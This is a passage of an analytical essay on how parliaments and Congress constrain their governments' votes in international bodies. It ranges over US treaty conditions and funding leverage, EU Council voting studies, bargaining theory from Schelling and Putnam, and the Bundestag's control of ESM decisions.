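The Senate found a more precise solution in 1997 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which created an organisation to verify its ban on those weapons. States adopt amendments at a special conference, where an amendment passes if a majority of all member states vote for it and none votes against. It then takes effect for every member once all the states that voted *yes* have ratified it. A country that abstained or stayed away would therefore be bound without ratifying it.

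One of the Senate's 28 conditions closes this gap by requiring an American representative to attend every amendment conference and vote either yes or no. A no vote blocks the amendment. After a yes vote, the amendment still cannot take effect until the United States ratifies it, and the condition also requires the president to seek the Senate's consent before ratifying. The Senate keeps control in both cases, although the condition does not require a particular vote.

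The condition works because its drafters matched it to the convention's voting rule, but it covers only amendments adopted at such conferences. A quicker procedure allows technical changes to the lists of controlled chemicals, and in 2019 member states used it to add the Novichok family of nerve agents. The Senate had asked only for notice, a report and consultation when additions to those lists were proposed.

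### Withholding money

The Constitution allows the government to spend money only if Congress has appropriated it. In 1985 Congress used this power to try to change the United Nations' voting rules. It ordered the government to cut the US contribution from 25% to 20% of the UN budget unless member states received votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly refused to give up one vote per country, but in December 1986 it agreed that a committee would seek consensus on the budget beforehand, which gave the largest contributors an informal veto.

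American debts to the UN grew in the 1990s, partly because Congress capped what the country would pay for peacekeeping. In 1999 Congress offered $926 million towards the debt, in stages, if the UN carried out a list of reforms. One was to reduce the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%, which the General Assembly did in December 2000. The Assembly reduced the American share of the peacekeeping budget by less than Congress had asked, and Congress relaxed that condition in 2001 and released most of the money.

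A country that withholds funding can also lose its vote. Laws from 1990 and 1994 prohibit American funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, did so in October 2011, the Obama administration wanted to continue paying but had to stop, and UNESCO lost 22% of its budget. In 2013 the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's general conference because of unpaid dues. These laws constrained the president more effectively than any voting instruction, but Palestine remained a member, and the United States had less influence over UNESCO's later decisions.

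Congress can cut funding abruptly, as it did with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France. The agreement creating the project took effect in October 2007. Two months later, Congress gave the American contribution $10.7 million for 2008, though the administration had requested $160 million. The cut came from a general squeeze on spending rather than a dispute over how ITER was run, and Congress increased the funding the next year. The other partners carried on building. Congress could stop America's payments, but doing so gave it no say over ITER's decisions.

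### The president's claim to control diplomacy

Presidents of both parties have denied that Congress may tell them how to vote. They cite their constitutional powers to receive foreign ambassadors, appoint American ones and make treaties. They also cite a 1936 Supreme Court opinion that called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. The executive branch infers from these sources a power to conduct diplomacy without interference. But the Constitution does not clearly assign diplomacy to the president alone. It requires the Senate's consent to appoint an ambassador or make a treaty, and it gives Congress power over foreign commerce, war and spending.

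The next step in the argument is that a vote in an international body is a form of diplomacy. In June 2009 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, used similar reasoning to conclude that Congress could not stop the State Department from sending delegations to UN bodies chaired by countries on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. The comparison to diplomacy is plausible for a speech or a negotiation. It is weaker for a vote at the World Bank, because that vote helps decide how the bank uses money that Congress provided, and because the American director holds an office that Congress created.

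For the argument to succeed, the president's power must also be *exclusive*, meaning that it prevails even over a statute. This is the main point of dispute. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1952 opinion that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when a president acts against the will of Congress. To win, the president must show that the Constitution leaves Congress no authority over the matter.

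Finally, the executive branch argues that Congress cannot use its control of money to impose an instruction it could not impose directly. Courts sometimes reject conditions on spending for this reason. But nobody disputes that Congress may refuse to fund the World Bank altogether, so the president has little protection if Congress informally threatens to do so unless the US votes as it wants.

Presidents usually put these objections in signing statements, written comments they issue when they sign a bill into law. George W. Bush often wrote that he would treat directions about negotiations with foreign governments and international organisations as "advisory". In June 2009 Obama signed a law that provided money for the IMF and required the administration to press for certain policies at the IMF and World Bank. He wrote that he would not treat those requirements as limiting his ability to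 engage in diplomacy.

The House responded on 9 July by voting 429 to 2 to deny money to an administration that disregarded these sections. Four senior Democrats, including Barney Frank, who chaired the committee responsible for the IMF and World Bank, then wrote to Obama to warn that Congress might refuse further money for both institutions. They had criticised Bush for the same practice. Their threat carried more weight because they belonged to Obama's party and had supported the IMF funding. A signing statement also does not prove disobedience, because a president can object to an instruction on principle and then follow it.

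### What the Supreme Court decided, and why it rarely gets the chance

The most relevant ruling, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), concerned a 2002 law in which Congress allowed Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to do this because presidents had declined to recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the president can recognise foreign states and their territory, and that Congress cannot force the president to contradict that recognition. Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented, wrote that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs.

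But the Court rejected the government's broader claim that the president has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations, which would have settled the dispute over votes. The majority declined "to acknowledge that unbounded power". It added that the "sole organ" phrase had not been necessary to the 1936 decision, and that the executive remains subject to Congress's ordinary checks in foreign affairs.

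The ruling therefore casts doubt on only some voting instructions. If a president recognised a Palestinian state, a law ordering a vote against its admission to the IMF might conflict with the president's recognition power, but an order to oppose loans to countries that do not audit their armies would not. The Court has not decided whether Congress may give the second kind of order, but its opinion supports the president less than the result might suggest.

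The courts may never answer this directly, because someone must first have standing, meaning a concrete personal injury that a court can remedy. Menachem Zivotofsky wanted his passport changed, and even so his case took 12 years and went to the Supreme Court twice. A loan approved with an improper American vote injures nobody so obviously. The Court ruled in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over a loss of legislative power. A whole chamber might have a better claim, but a majority would have to authorise the lawsuit. The German challengers to the Lisbon Treaty did not face a comparable barrier to standing.

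Lawsuits over money face similar obstacles. In August 2025 the Trump administration proposed cancelling $4.9 billion in foreign aid, including contributions to the UN, so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while the case continued, finding that the groups probably could not sue under the law that governs such cancellations. Congress can therefore keep money from an international body more reliably than it can make a president pay.

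The legal dispute threatens voting instructions most, because they tell the president's representatives what position to take. Rules on new financial commitments and treaty amendments are safer, since the Constitution clearly gives Congress or the Senate a part in both. Bessent's request shows that even an administration with an unusually broad view of presidential power has treated the quota increase as something it cannot accept without Congress.

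### Does Congress get its way despite the objections?

*Congress Underestimated* (2013), by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, challenges the common view, which Moravcsik shares, that international organisations weaken legislatures. In a case study of the World Bank, she finds that Congress has influenced American policy there for decades, and that the executive branch has largely followed Congress's instructions despite objecting to them.

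One example is the Pelosi Amendment, a 1989 law that barred American directors from supporting projects with significant environmental effects unless an assessment of those effects had been available for at least 120 days before the vote. Compliance depended on whether the assessment had been available in time, so a director could not satisfy the law by stating a general concern for the environment. The rule also gave bank staff who wanted American support a reason to produce assessments earlier. The World Bank strengthened its own assessment rules in the same period, though environmental groups and other governments were also pressing it to do so.

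Congress used money more directly in 1993. Frank's subcommittee held back part of the American contribution to the International Development Association, the World Bank fund for the poorest countries, while it pressed for an independent body to hear complaints from people harmed by bank projects. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel that September. The bank needed Congress's money for the fund, but it also had other reasons to act, since criticism of a dam project in India had already damaged its reputation.

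The fund asks governments for new money about every three years, so the Treasury knows that it will soon have to return to Congress. If it ignores an instruction, Congress could refuse the next contribution. The Congressional Research Service says that members' opinions at hearings also often affect policy, even without a new law. Congress can therefore influence votes that no court will review.

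Daugirdas's case is persuasive for the World Bank but may not apply to other international bodies. The United States is the bank's largest shareholder, the bank needs regular contributions, and well-organised campaign groups monitor it for Congress. A body that had received all its money at the start, or earned its own, would give Congress fewer opportunities to exert influence. Her study appeared before the recent attempts to withhold money that Congress had approved, and before presidents began withdrawing the country from many international bodies.

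### Leaving without Congress

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and it left a year later. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more organisations and agreements, including the UN's framework convention on climate change, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Congress did not vote on any of these decisions.

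The WHO case shows that a condition Congress attaches to its consent may do little to restrain a determined president. Congress authorised American membership in 1948 by a joint resolution, which has the force of law. The resolution reserved the United States' right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid its dues in full for the current financial year. Trump gave notice, but the country left owing about $260 million. The State Department argued that the law did not require payment before departure.

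The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since treated withdrawal as their own decision. This weakens every control that depends on membership, because a president who dislikes Congress's instructions for a body can withdraw the United States from it instead.

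Congress can continue to appropriate money, and it has resisted some of the administration's cuts, but funding an international organisation does not make the United States a member. For 2027 the president requested $37.79 billion for diplomacy, foreign aid and international organisations, 26.8% less than Congress had provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*.

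In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress. The law also bars the use of federal money for an unauthorised withdrawal. No president has tested it. One who did would probably argue that the president alone has the power to end treaties, a question the Supreme Court has never decided.

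## Do parliamentary instructions change what the body decides?

In April 2004 the German government voted against an EU regulation on statistics about the information society because the Bundesrat had unanimously asked it to. No other country voted no, and the regulation passed. *National parliamentary control and voting in the Council of the European Union* (Van Gruisen and Crombez, 2019) cites the case as an example of parliamentary influence, but the Bundesrat influenced only the German vote. An instruction can affect a government's negotiating position, its final vote and the international body's decision, but a parliament may change the position and the vote without changing the decision.

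It is hard to tell whether an instruction changed a government's position, because ministers may have held the same view anyway. The effect is clearest when a minister has to reverse course. The Dutch justice minister Ard van der Steur had helped to negotiate the plan for a European Public Prosecutor's Office, but opposed it in June 2016 after parliament voted against it. Votes are much easier to count, but the effect on the body's decision is the hardest to measure, because one has to estimate what the other governments would have agreed to if the parliament had not intervened.

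### Why tied hands can help a negotiator

The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator with strict orders is often in a stronger position than one who is free to compromise. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets the house at that price.

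A legislature can strengthen a government's bargaining position by limiting what it can concede, much as a buyer can strengthen his by making a bet that he would lose if he paid above a set price. In Schelling's example, an American administration negotiates under a statute, and its partners can see that Congress will not meet in time to change the law.

The tactic works only if the other side knows about the limit and believes it will hold. Many European mandates fail one of these conditions. Finland's Grand Committee deliberates in private, and the Danish government normally does not publish how much weight it gives each of its demands. According to Johansson's study of the Swedish parliament's EU committee, ministers have consulted the committee in the middle of a summit to get a new mandate. This helps avoid deadlock, but it also shows other governments that Sweden's limits can change.

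Schelling noticed another weakness, which is that the seller can offer the third person a small payment to cancel the bet. Other governments can likewise make an offer directly to a reluctant parliament.

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) builds a more general account on this idea. It describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. The leader's "win-set" contains every agreement that would win approval at home if the only alternative were no agreement. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a government in the way Schelling describes. During talks on the Panama Canal, for example, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set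 also raises the risk that the talks end with no agreement.

Suppose two states have to divide 100 units of some benefit and get nothing if they fail to agree. With no constraints, they would split it equally. Then one state's parliament passes a law against accepting less than 60. The other government can have 40 or nothing, so it takes 40, and the first state gains ten units from its law. But if both parliaments pass such a law, the minimums add up to 120, so no division satisfies both and each state gets nothing.

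Whether a parliament should take this gamble depends on the probability, *q*, that the other parliament does the same. A parliament that demands 60 gets 60 if the other makes no demand and nothing if it does, for an average of 60(1 − *q*). A parliament that makes no demand gets 50 if the other makes none and 40 if it does, for an average of 50 − 10*q*. Demanding 60 is better only if *q* is below 0.2, so a parliament that thinks a matching demand is more likely than that should leave its government free.

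Modest demands can also cause deadlock when more states take part. An equal split of the 100 units among nine states gives each about 11.1. If all nine parliaments insist on 12, their demands total 108, so no split can satisfy them all.

The timing of an instruction matters too. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B:

- 45% of a country's legislators prefer A to no agreement, and no agreement to B.
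- 45% prefer B to no agreement, and no agreement to A.
- 10% like B best but would accept A.

Either agreement would pass with 55% if the government put it to a final vote in parliament. But if legislators choose between the two beforehand to instruct the government, B beats A by 55% to 45%, and the government may no longer accept A. If the foreign partner can accept only A, the instruction prevents an agreement that both countries would have approved. Prior approval of a finished text avoids this problem, but it leaves parliament with the take-it-or-leave-it choice that Moravcsik described.

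### What the voting records show

The EU's Council publishes its votes on legislation, so researchers can test whether governments with strong parliaments vote differently. *Signals to their parliaments?* (Hagemann, Bailer and Herzog, 2019) covers all 1,722 legislative acts that the Council adopted between May 2004 and the end of 2016. At least one country voted against 219 of them (13%). If abstentions are counted as opposition, at least one country openly opposed 404 (23%).

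They then ran a regression on the votes up to 2014, using an index of each parliament's formal powers over EU business. They controlled for other likely causes of opposition, including the size of the country's economy, its payments to and receipts from the EU budget, and how its government and public felt about European integration. Other things being equal, a government was more than twice as likely to vote no or abstain if its parliament had the strongest powers in the sample (Denmark's) than if it had the weakest (Luxembourg's and Belgium's). The likelihood was small even for Denmark, because governments nearly always vote yes.

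Hagemann and colleagues think that governments cast these votes to show people at home that they took a stand. A government that expects to be outvoted gains little in Brussels by voting no and may annoy partners whose help it will need later. The written statements that governments can attach to their votes fit this explanation. Governments with stronger parliaments filed more negative statements, but not more neutral or positive ones. A government was also more than twice as likely to file a negative statement just before a national election as at the start of its term. The study does not establish whether members of parliament notice these votes or statements.

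Van Gruisen and Crombez note that a government that dislikes a proposal can vote no, abstain, or vote yes and attach a critical statement. Diplomats they interviewed regarded a no vote as by far the most hostile option. In their model, a government that chooses a milder option earns goodwill from its partners, which it may later turn into concessions, but it risks punishment at home through hostile questions, bad publicity or a vote of no confidence. It votes no if the expected punishment outweighs the goodwill. Parliament can therefore push a government to vote no only if it has both the power to punish and a reason to use it.

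They tested this on 1,387 proposals decided by qualified majority between 2004 and 2014, measuring parliament's motivation by hostility to the EU among voters and parties. In countries that were members before 2004, the results matched the model. Where parliament was strong, the estimated chance that a dissenting government would vote no rose from 15% to almost 90% as hostility went from low to high. Where parliament was weak, hostility made little difference.

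Van Gruisen and Crombez found no such effect in the countries that joined from 2004 onwards, although those parliaments have strong formal powers. They suggest several reasons, among them that most of these states are small, receive a lot of EU money and were keen to fit in. The result suggests that a rule copied from one parliament may not work the same way in another.

Hagemann and colleagues find that strong parliaments make governments dissent more often, while Van Gruisen and Crombez conclude that parliaments affect only the form of dissent. These findings may both be right, because the second study mainly compares each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries such as Denmark and Luxembourg. The first study's result depends largely on those differences, which could also have causes that neither study measured, such as a political culture that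 produces both a demanding parliament and stubborn ministers.

Neither study gives much reason to think that these votes change EU law. At least one government dissented on 514 of the proposals that Van Gruisen and Crombez examined. The result could have been different on only eight of them if a government that only filed a critical statement had abstained or voted no. The chair usually makes sure a proposal has a majority before calling a vote. However, the data cover only acts that the Council approved. If governments abandoned or rewrote a proposal because they feared a parliament would object, the count of no votes would not show that parliament's influence.

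### Do constrained governments get better terms?

Researchers looking for influence on the content of decisions have to compare what governments wanted at the start with what they got. *Nash versus Schelling?* (Bailer and Schneider, 2006) did this for the Council, using governments' opening positions on 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals.

One study tested whether governments in the Council of the EU gain bargaining power from constraints at home, as Schelling argued. It started with a standard bargaining model, which predicts a compromise from all the participants' positions and how much each would lose if talks failed. It then added three measures of domestic constraint: parliament's institutional power over the government, the ideological distance between the government and parliament's EU committee, and whether the government had made threats. If such constraints gave governments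 bargaining power, the new models should have predicted the results clearly better than the standard one, but they did not do much better.

One case behind this finding was a law on what manufacturers could sell as chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands objected to vegetable fats other than cocoa butter. The Belgian and French governments, under pressure from their chocolate industries, helped delay the law for years. The final law allowed up to six such fats despite these objections, but the constrained governments won a condition that the fats come from developing countries.

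Johansson's *Negotiations as Usual*, a later study of the Council, argues that Bailer and Schneider were wrong to look for constraints in parliaments' formal powers. Those powers stay the same from one proposal to the next, whereas political trouble at home depends on the issue. Ordinary EU laws also need no ratification, so a minister cannot credibly threaten that parliament will reject the deal later. Finally, a constraint can hardly affect the negotiations if nobody mentions it during them.

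Johansson therefore studied what negotiators say. He interviewed 36 officials and used a survey of 249 to find out which governments' representatives often cited difficulties at home and which had influence. Those who cited such difficulties more often tended to have more influence. A negotiator who received 30% of a working group's mentions for citing them, the highest share in the data, could expect a share of the group's influence ratings about 4.5 percentage points higher than one who received no mentions. Germany's larger economy gives it a similar advantage over Austria. The relationship was nearly three times as strong in groups that decided by unanimity, where a government can refuse to give way.

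This is some support for the bargaining theory, but influence here means reputation among colleagues, and influential negotiators may talk more about everything, including their parliaments. Johansson found no significant relationship for countries with economies smaller than Finland's. The relationship was also clearest for governments with weak parliaments, which is some evidence against the idea that stronger parliamentary powers make a minister's warnings more persuasive. His interviews suggest that formal powers may matter so little because officials seldom cited domestic difficulties as an ultimatum. They mostly cited them to show which issues mattered most to them, so that they could trade support on others.

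### Controlling the vote and losing the decision

In 2019 a committee of Austria's National Council adopted a legally binding opinion that required the government to reject the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur. Some members of the coalition that governed in 2026 supported the agreement, so the opinion may well have decided how Austria voted.

The member states' ambassadors voted on 9 January 2026. RTÉ's *Writing was on the wall prior to EU-Mercosur vote* reports that Austria voted no with France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland, Belgium abstained, and the other 21 countries voted yes. The Council of the European Union's official minutes, *Summary Record* (2026), state only that the ambassadors agreed and that governments would complete the decision in writing. They do not list the votes, so a parliament that wanted to check on its minister would have needed another source.

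Austria's vote did not change the outcome. Opponents and abstainers together had to represent more than 35% of the EU's population to block the agreement, and the six countries that withheld support had roughly 31%, including about two percentage points from Austria. Il Sole 24 Ore attributes the result to the yes vote of Italy, which has around 13% of the population. If Italy had joined the opponents, they would have blocked the agreement with or without Austria.

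Governments that wanted the deal had good reason to concentrate on Italy. It had enough voting weight to decide the outcome and was open to an offer, neither of which was true of Austria. In mid-December 2025 the agreement failed to reach a qualified majority, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had to postpone the signing. She then proposed budget and regulatory changes on agriculture to win Italy over, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks*.

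Schelling's tactic did not apply to the Austrian case for two reasons. The parliament in the 100-unit example said what it would accept, whereas Austria's had ordered a rejection, so other governments had nothing to offer short of abandoning the agreement. The other states also did not need Austria's consent. Van Gruisen and Crombez warn that negotiators under strict orders may be ignored in bodies that decide by majority, and suggest that parliaments may do better to give them more freedom to negotiate.

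A legislature can control how its country votes at the World Bank without changing the result, even when that country is the bank's largest shareholder. An American law of 1996 requires the country's directors at international lenders to oppose loans to any state on the US government's list of sponsors of terrorism, which included Iran. In May 2000 the World Bank's board considered lending Iran $232 million for health care and sewerage projects. The American director opposed the loans, but the board approved them. The United States had about 16% of the votes, and approval needed only a majority.

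American law does not generally apply inside these institutions, as GAO notes of the IMF, so Congress instructs the American director rather than the institution. Congress used a different method after the World Bank lent Iran $460 million in 1993. It reduced the American contribution to the bank by the amount of the loans, and the bank approved no new loans to Iran for several years. The bank may have had other reasons to stop, but it could not overrule Congress on the size of the American contribution.

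### When one parliament can stop everyone

Instructions have a much larger effect where a decision needs every country's consent. In July 2011, eurozone leaders agreed to enlarge a fund that lent to member states in financial trouble. All 17 countries had to approve the change at home. By 11 October, 16 had done so, leaving only the parliament of Slovakia, which was responsible for about 1% of the fund's guarantees.

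Freedom and Solidarity, a party in the governing coalition, objected that Slovak taxpayers should not have to guarantee the debts of richer countries. Prime Minister Iveta Radičová tried to force its members to back the guarantees by making the vote a question of confidence in her government. Only 55 of parliament's 150 members voted in favour, when she needed 76, and the government fell.

The enlarged fund was only two days late. Smer, the main opposition party, supported the fund but had refused to help the government survive. Once the other parties agreed to an early election, Smer voted in favour, and the measure passed on 13 October with 114 votes. Freedom and Solidarity lost half its seats in the election the following March.

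The Belgian region of Wallonia won more by refusing. In October 2016 the EU and Canada were ready to sign CETA, the trade agreement that German litigants were challenging that month. EU governments treated it as an agreement that every member state had to sign, and the Belgian government could not sign without the consent of its regions. On 14 October the Walloon parliament voted 46 to 16 to withhold consent, citing worries about farming, public services and the special tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. Wallonia had about 3.6 million inhabitants, less than 1% of the EU's population.

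EU and Canadian negotiators then dealt directly with Paul Magnette, the head of the Walloon government, as the seller in Schelling's example might go to the person who took the bet. The summit planned for 27 October could not go ahead, but that day Belgium's governments reached a compromise under which Belgium would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investment tribunals were lawful. The Walloon parliament then consented, and CETA was signed on 30 October. Its text did not change, and in 2019 the Court ruled the tribunals compatible with EU law.

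Putnam calls cases like these "involuntary defection". Radičová and the Belgian prime minister both wanted to keep their promises to other governments but could not get the parliamentary approval they needed. Such failures make a country's future promises less believable, even if nobody doubts its ministers' good faith.

His theory also helps to explain why Wallonia won a concession and the Slovak party did not. People who would lose little if talks failed are free to reject more agreements. Wallonia could manage without a Canadian trade deal for another year. Slovakia used the euro and would have suffered if the rescue fund had failed during a debt crisis, so most of its MPs wanted the measure to pass. The United States was in an even stronger position than Wallonia when Congress held up the IMF's 2010 quota reform for five years, because the delay did it very little harm.

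After a parliament uses its veto, governments can design the next agreement so that it doesn't need that parliament's approval. The minutes of the Mercosur meeting list both a broad partnership, to which the EU and all its member states are parties, and an interim trade agreement, to which only the EU is a party. The interim agreement can take effect without ratification by national or regional parliaments, so a Walloon refusal could still stop the partnership but not the trade terms. This is the choice of legal form that Moravcsik described.

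### The arithmetic of many consents

Suppose a body requires unanimity and has nine members, each of which needs its parliament's consent to vote yes. If each parliament independently consents to 90% of proposals, the chance that a proposal passes is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so most proposals fail even though each parliament rarely refuses.

If the body needs only six of its nine members to vote yes, it can still act when up to three parliaments refuse. The chance that at least six consent is about 99%. The table shows how this chance varies with the threshold and with how often each parliament consents.

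| Consents needed, out of nine | Each parliament consents 80% of the time | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | 13% | 39% | 63% |
| Eight | 44% | 77% | 93% |
| Seven | 74% | 95% | 99% |
| Six | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

A nine-member body that requires unanimity would pass nine proposals in ten only if each parliament consented almost 99% of the time. Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the last two consents. If each parliament consents 90% of the time, raising the threshold from six consents to seven lowers the share of proposals that pass by about four percentage points, while raising it from seven to nine lowers it by more than 55.

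Real parliaments do not decide independently, because they vote on the same text and a bad proposal will put off several of them at once. Parties with similar views in different countries also follow one another's arguments. Van Gruisen and Crombez's results imply that, in the older EU member states, each additional no vote by another government raises by about three-quarters the odds that a dissenting government will also vote no. That could be because the first government to vote no takes most of the blame, or because some proposals are more objectionable than others.

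Unanimity is easier to reach when parliaments tend to refuse the same proposals than when they refuse independently. Suppose nine proposals in ten are routine and each parliament accepts them 98% of the time, while the tenth is controversial and each accepts it only 18% of the time. The average rate of consent is still 90%, but all nine parliaments agree on about 75% of proposals, compared with 39% if refusals were independent. The chance of at least six consents, however, falls from 99% to 90%, because the controversial proposals nearly always fail. A lower threshold therefore protects a body much better against an isolated refusal than against an objection most parliaments share.

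Parliaments also react to one another's decisions. By the time Slovakia voted, 16 countries had approved the rescue fund, and Slovakia would clearly be responsible if it failed. This put heavy pressure on Slovak politicians to consent, but it also gave Smer the chance to demand an election. Governments anticipate refusals too, and may soften or drop a proposal before any parliament votes. How often parliaments consent therefore depends partly on the approval threshold. If every parliament has a veto, negotiators have a reason to write texts that all of them can accept, which makes the texts weaker and the talks slower.

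### Paralysis or protection?

The best argument for letting one parliament block a decision is that its citizens would otherwise have to live with decisions made by governments they cannot vote out. A veto forces the majority to change the proposal or compensate those who would lose from it. Slovakia's taxpayers had a reasonable complaint, because their country was poorer than several of those whose debts it was helping to guarantee.

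However, a veto protects people who prefer the status quo, and they are not always the ones who most need protection. People in countries that needed the rescue fund would have suffered if it had failed, and they had no vote in Slovakia either. A parliament's refusal may not represent its own country's views. Most Slovak MPs supported the fund when it was defeated, but Smer wanted to bring down the government. Magnette's party was in opposition at the federal level in Belgium and had its own reasons to make trouble for the federal government, although the Walloon parliament had also been raising concerns about CETA for more than a year.

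The case for a veto is therefore strongest when a decision takes away a country's power to object later, as when the EU moves a subject to majority voting. A mistake of that kind is hard to undo, whereas a delay usually does little harm. The case is weaker for routine business, where nine vetoes would block many useful decisions to stop a few bad ones, and weakest in an emergency, when doing nothing may do the most damage. If a project can go ahead without everyone, governments can also let a reluctant country stay out, as they did with the Netherlands when they set up the European Public Prosecutor's Office. This protects the minority and lets the majority proceed, but it doesn't help a country that the project would harm even if it stayed out.

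A threshold between a simple majority and unanimity avoids most deadlocks, but which minorities can still block a decision depends on how the body counts votes. The eurozone's permanent rescue fund, which replaced the one that Slovakia had held up, normally needs unanimity for a new loan. In an emergency that threatens the eurozone's stability, votes representing 85% of the fund's capital are enough. Slovakia holds less than 1%, so it cannot block an emergency loan alone, but Germany, France and Italy each hold more than 15% and still can. The German government must vote no if the Bundestag has not approved the loan.

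## Can a parliament control a vote that must be fast or secret?

A debt crisis can move faster than a parliament, and some rescue measures fail if they become public in advance. A hard test of prior parliamentary approval is therefore the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the eurozone's permanent rescue fund, which lends to member states in danger of running out of money. Its founding treaty of 2012 set its capital at €700 billion. Germany committed €190 billion (27%) of this, mostly as a promise to pay if asked.

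### Who approves which decision

National finance ministers sit on the ESM's Board of Governors, which decides whether to help a country. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur finanziellen Beteiligung am Europäischen Stabilitätsmechanismus* (2012), or ESM Financing Act, divides control over the German vote among three parliamentary bodies. The table shows the division in the original Act, adopted in June 2012.

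| Who must approve | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Full Bundestag | Granting aid to a country; the loan agreement and its economic conditions; changing the fund's capital or its maximum lending |
| Budget committee | Adding a new form of aid without raising the total; important changes to a loan's conditions; the governors' calls for capital; guidelines on lending, borrowing and investment; rules on professional secrecy |
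| Confidential panel | Buying a country's bonds on the secondary market, where investors trade existing bonds, if the government shows that even the discussion must stay secret |

Increasing the fund's capital or changing the list of ways it can help also requires a federal law. But before voting to pay out an instalment of an approved loan, the government only has to consult the budget committee and take account of its opinion. The full Bundestag can take over any of the committee's decisions by a simple majority.

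If the responsible body has not approved a proposal on its list, the German representative must vote no and may not abstain. The representative must also attend, because unanimity in the ESM counts only the members that take part in the vote, and a minister could otherwise let a loan pass by staying away.

The ESM cannot make new loans against the Bundestag's will, but in some cases it can demand money from its members without the Bundestag's approval. *Kein Geld ohne Parlament* (Calliess, 2012) therefore goes too far in concluding that the ESM cannot take decisions against the Bundestag's will. If the fund is about to miss a payment to its creditors, its managing director can call in capital, and members must pay within seven days. The fund's directors can also call in capital to cover losses, by a simple majority that Germany cannot block.

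The Constitutional Court accepted this because the Bundestag approves the loans that could lead to such losses. A member that misses a payment loses all its votes in the ESM, much as the United States lost its vote in UNESCO. If Germany missed one, the Bundestag would have no German vote to control. The Court therefore expected the Bundestag to budget for these calls in advance.

### Nine members in place of 620

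The confidential panel is what remains of a more ambitious plan. In 2011 eurozone leaders gave the ESM's temporary predecessor new powers, including bond purchases. That autumn the Bundestag passed a law under which nine members of its budget committee would decide on its behalf in cases of "particular urgency or confidentiality". Three measures against a spreading crisis would normally qualify: precautionary credit lines, loans to help a state rescue its banks, and secondary-market bond purchases. The government could claim urgency or confidentiality for many other measures too.

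The Bundestag elected the panel's nine members on 26 October 2011. Two other members of the Bundestag went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which suspended the panel the day after the vote. In February 2012 the court unanimously limited the panel to decisions on secondary-market purchases (*2 BvE 8/11*).

The judges started from the principle that all members are equal. The Bundestag represents the people through all its members, and the full chamber should decide major budget questions in public debate. The law took away the right of 611 members to speak, ask questions and vote on such matters. The Court held that only a reason of constitutional weight could justify this exclusion, and that it could go no further than necessary.

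The government and the Bundestag argued that a crisis could spread within days or even hours. The government noted that political events had raised the yield on Italian bonds by almost one percentage point in a single day. But the judges found no measure that would fail simply because the full chamber had to deal with it, since each required many preparatory steps. The panel was also not well designed for speed, because it had no substitutes and a few absences could prevent it from deciding. The budget committee had 41 members, 41 substitutes and a quorum of 21, so it could take over if the full chamber could not meet in time.

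Secrecy was a better reason, but only for the fund's purchases of bonds on the secondary market. The Bundestag already had rules for handling classified documents, and members who break them commit an offence. These rules can protect a document's contents, but they are little use when even the fact that members are meeting must stay secret. The finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, persuaded the Court that a purchase would fail if news of the plan leaked. Traders could, for example, buy the bonds first and sell them to the fund at a higher price.

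The other two measures could not be secret in this way. A state has to apply for a credit line, and the public would normally hear about the application. A loan for rescuing banks was available only after private investors and the state itself had tried and failed to provide enough money.

The judges added two safeguards. First, the panel had to reflect the parties' strength in the Bundestag. The original panel had given the Christian Democrats three seats and the Free Democrats two, when the usual formula gave them four and one. Second, the government had to inform the whole Bundestag, without waiting for a request, as soon as the reason for secrecy no longer applied.

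According to cep, claims that the Court had endorsed the panel in principle bordered on misleading the public, because the judges had only permitted, not required, the Bundestag to delegate decisions on bond purchases. The ESM Financing Act stays within that narrow exception. It provides for substitutes, requires the government to justify its claim of confidentiality, and lets the panel reject that claim and return the decision to the full chamber or the budget committee.

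### Secrecy rules inside the fund

A parliament also needs information to decide whether to approve a loan, but the ESM treaty made the fund's documents inviolable and imposed professional secrecy on everyone who worked for it. The treaty gave national parliaments a right to certain information about the fund's accounts, but did not otherwise exempt them from these rules.

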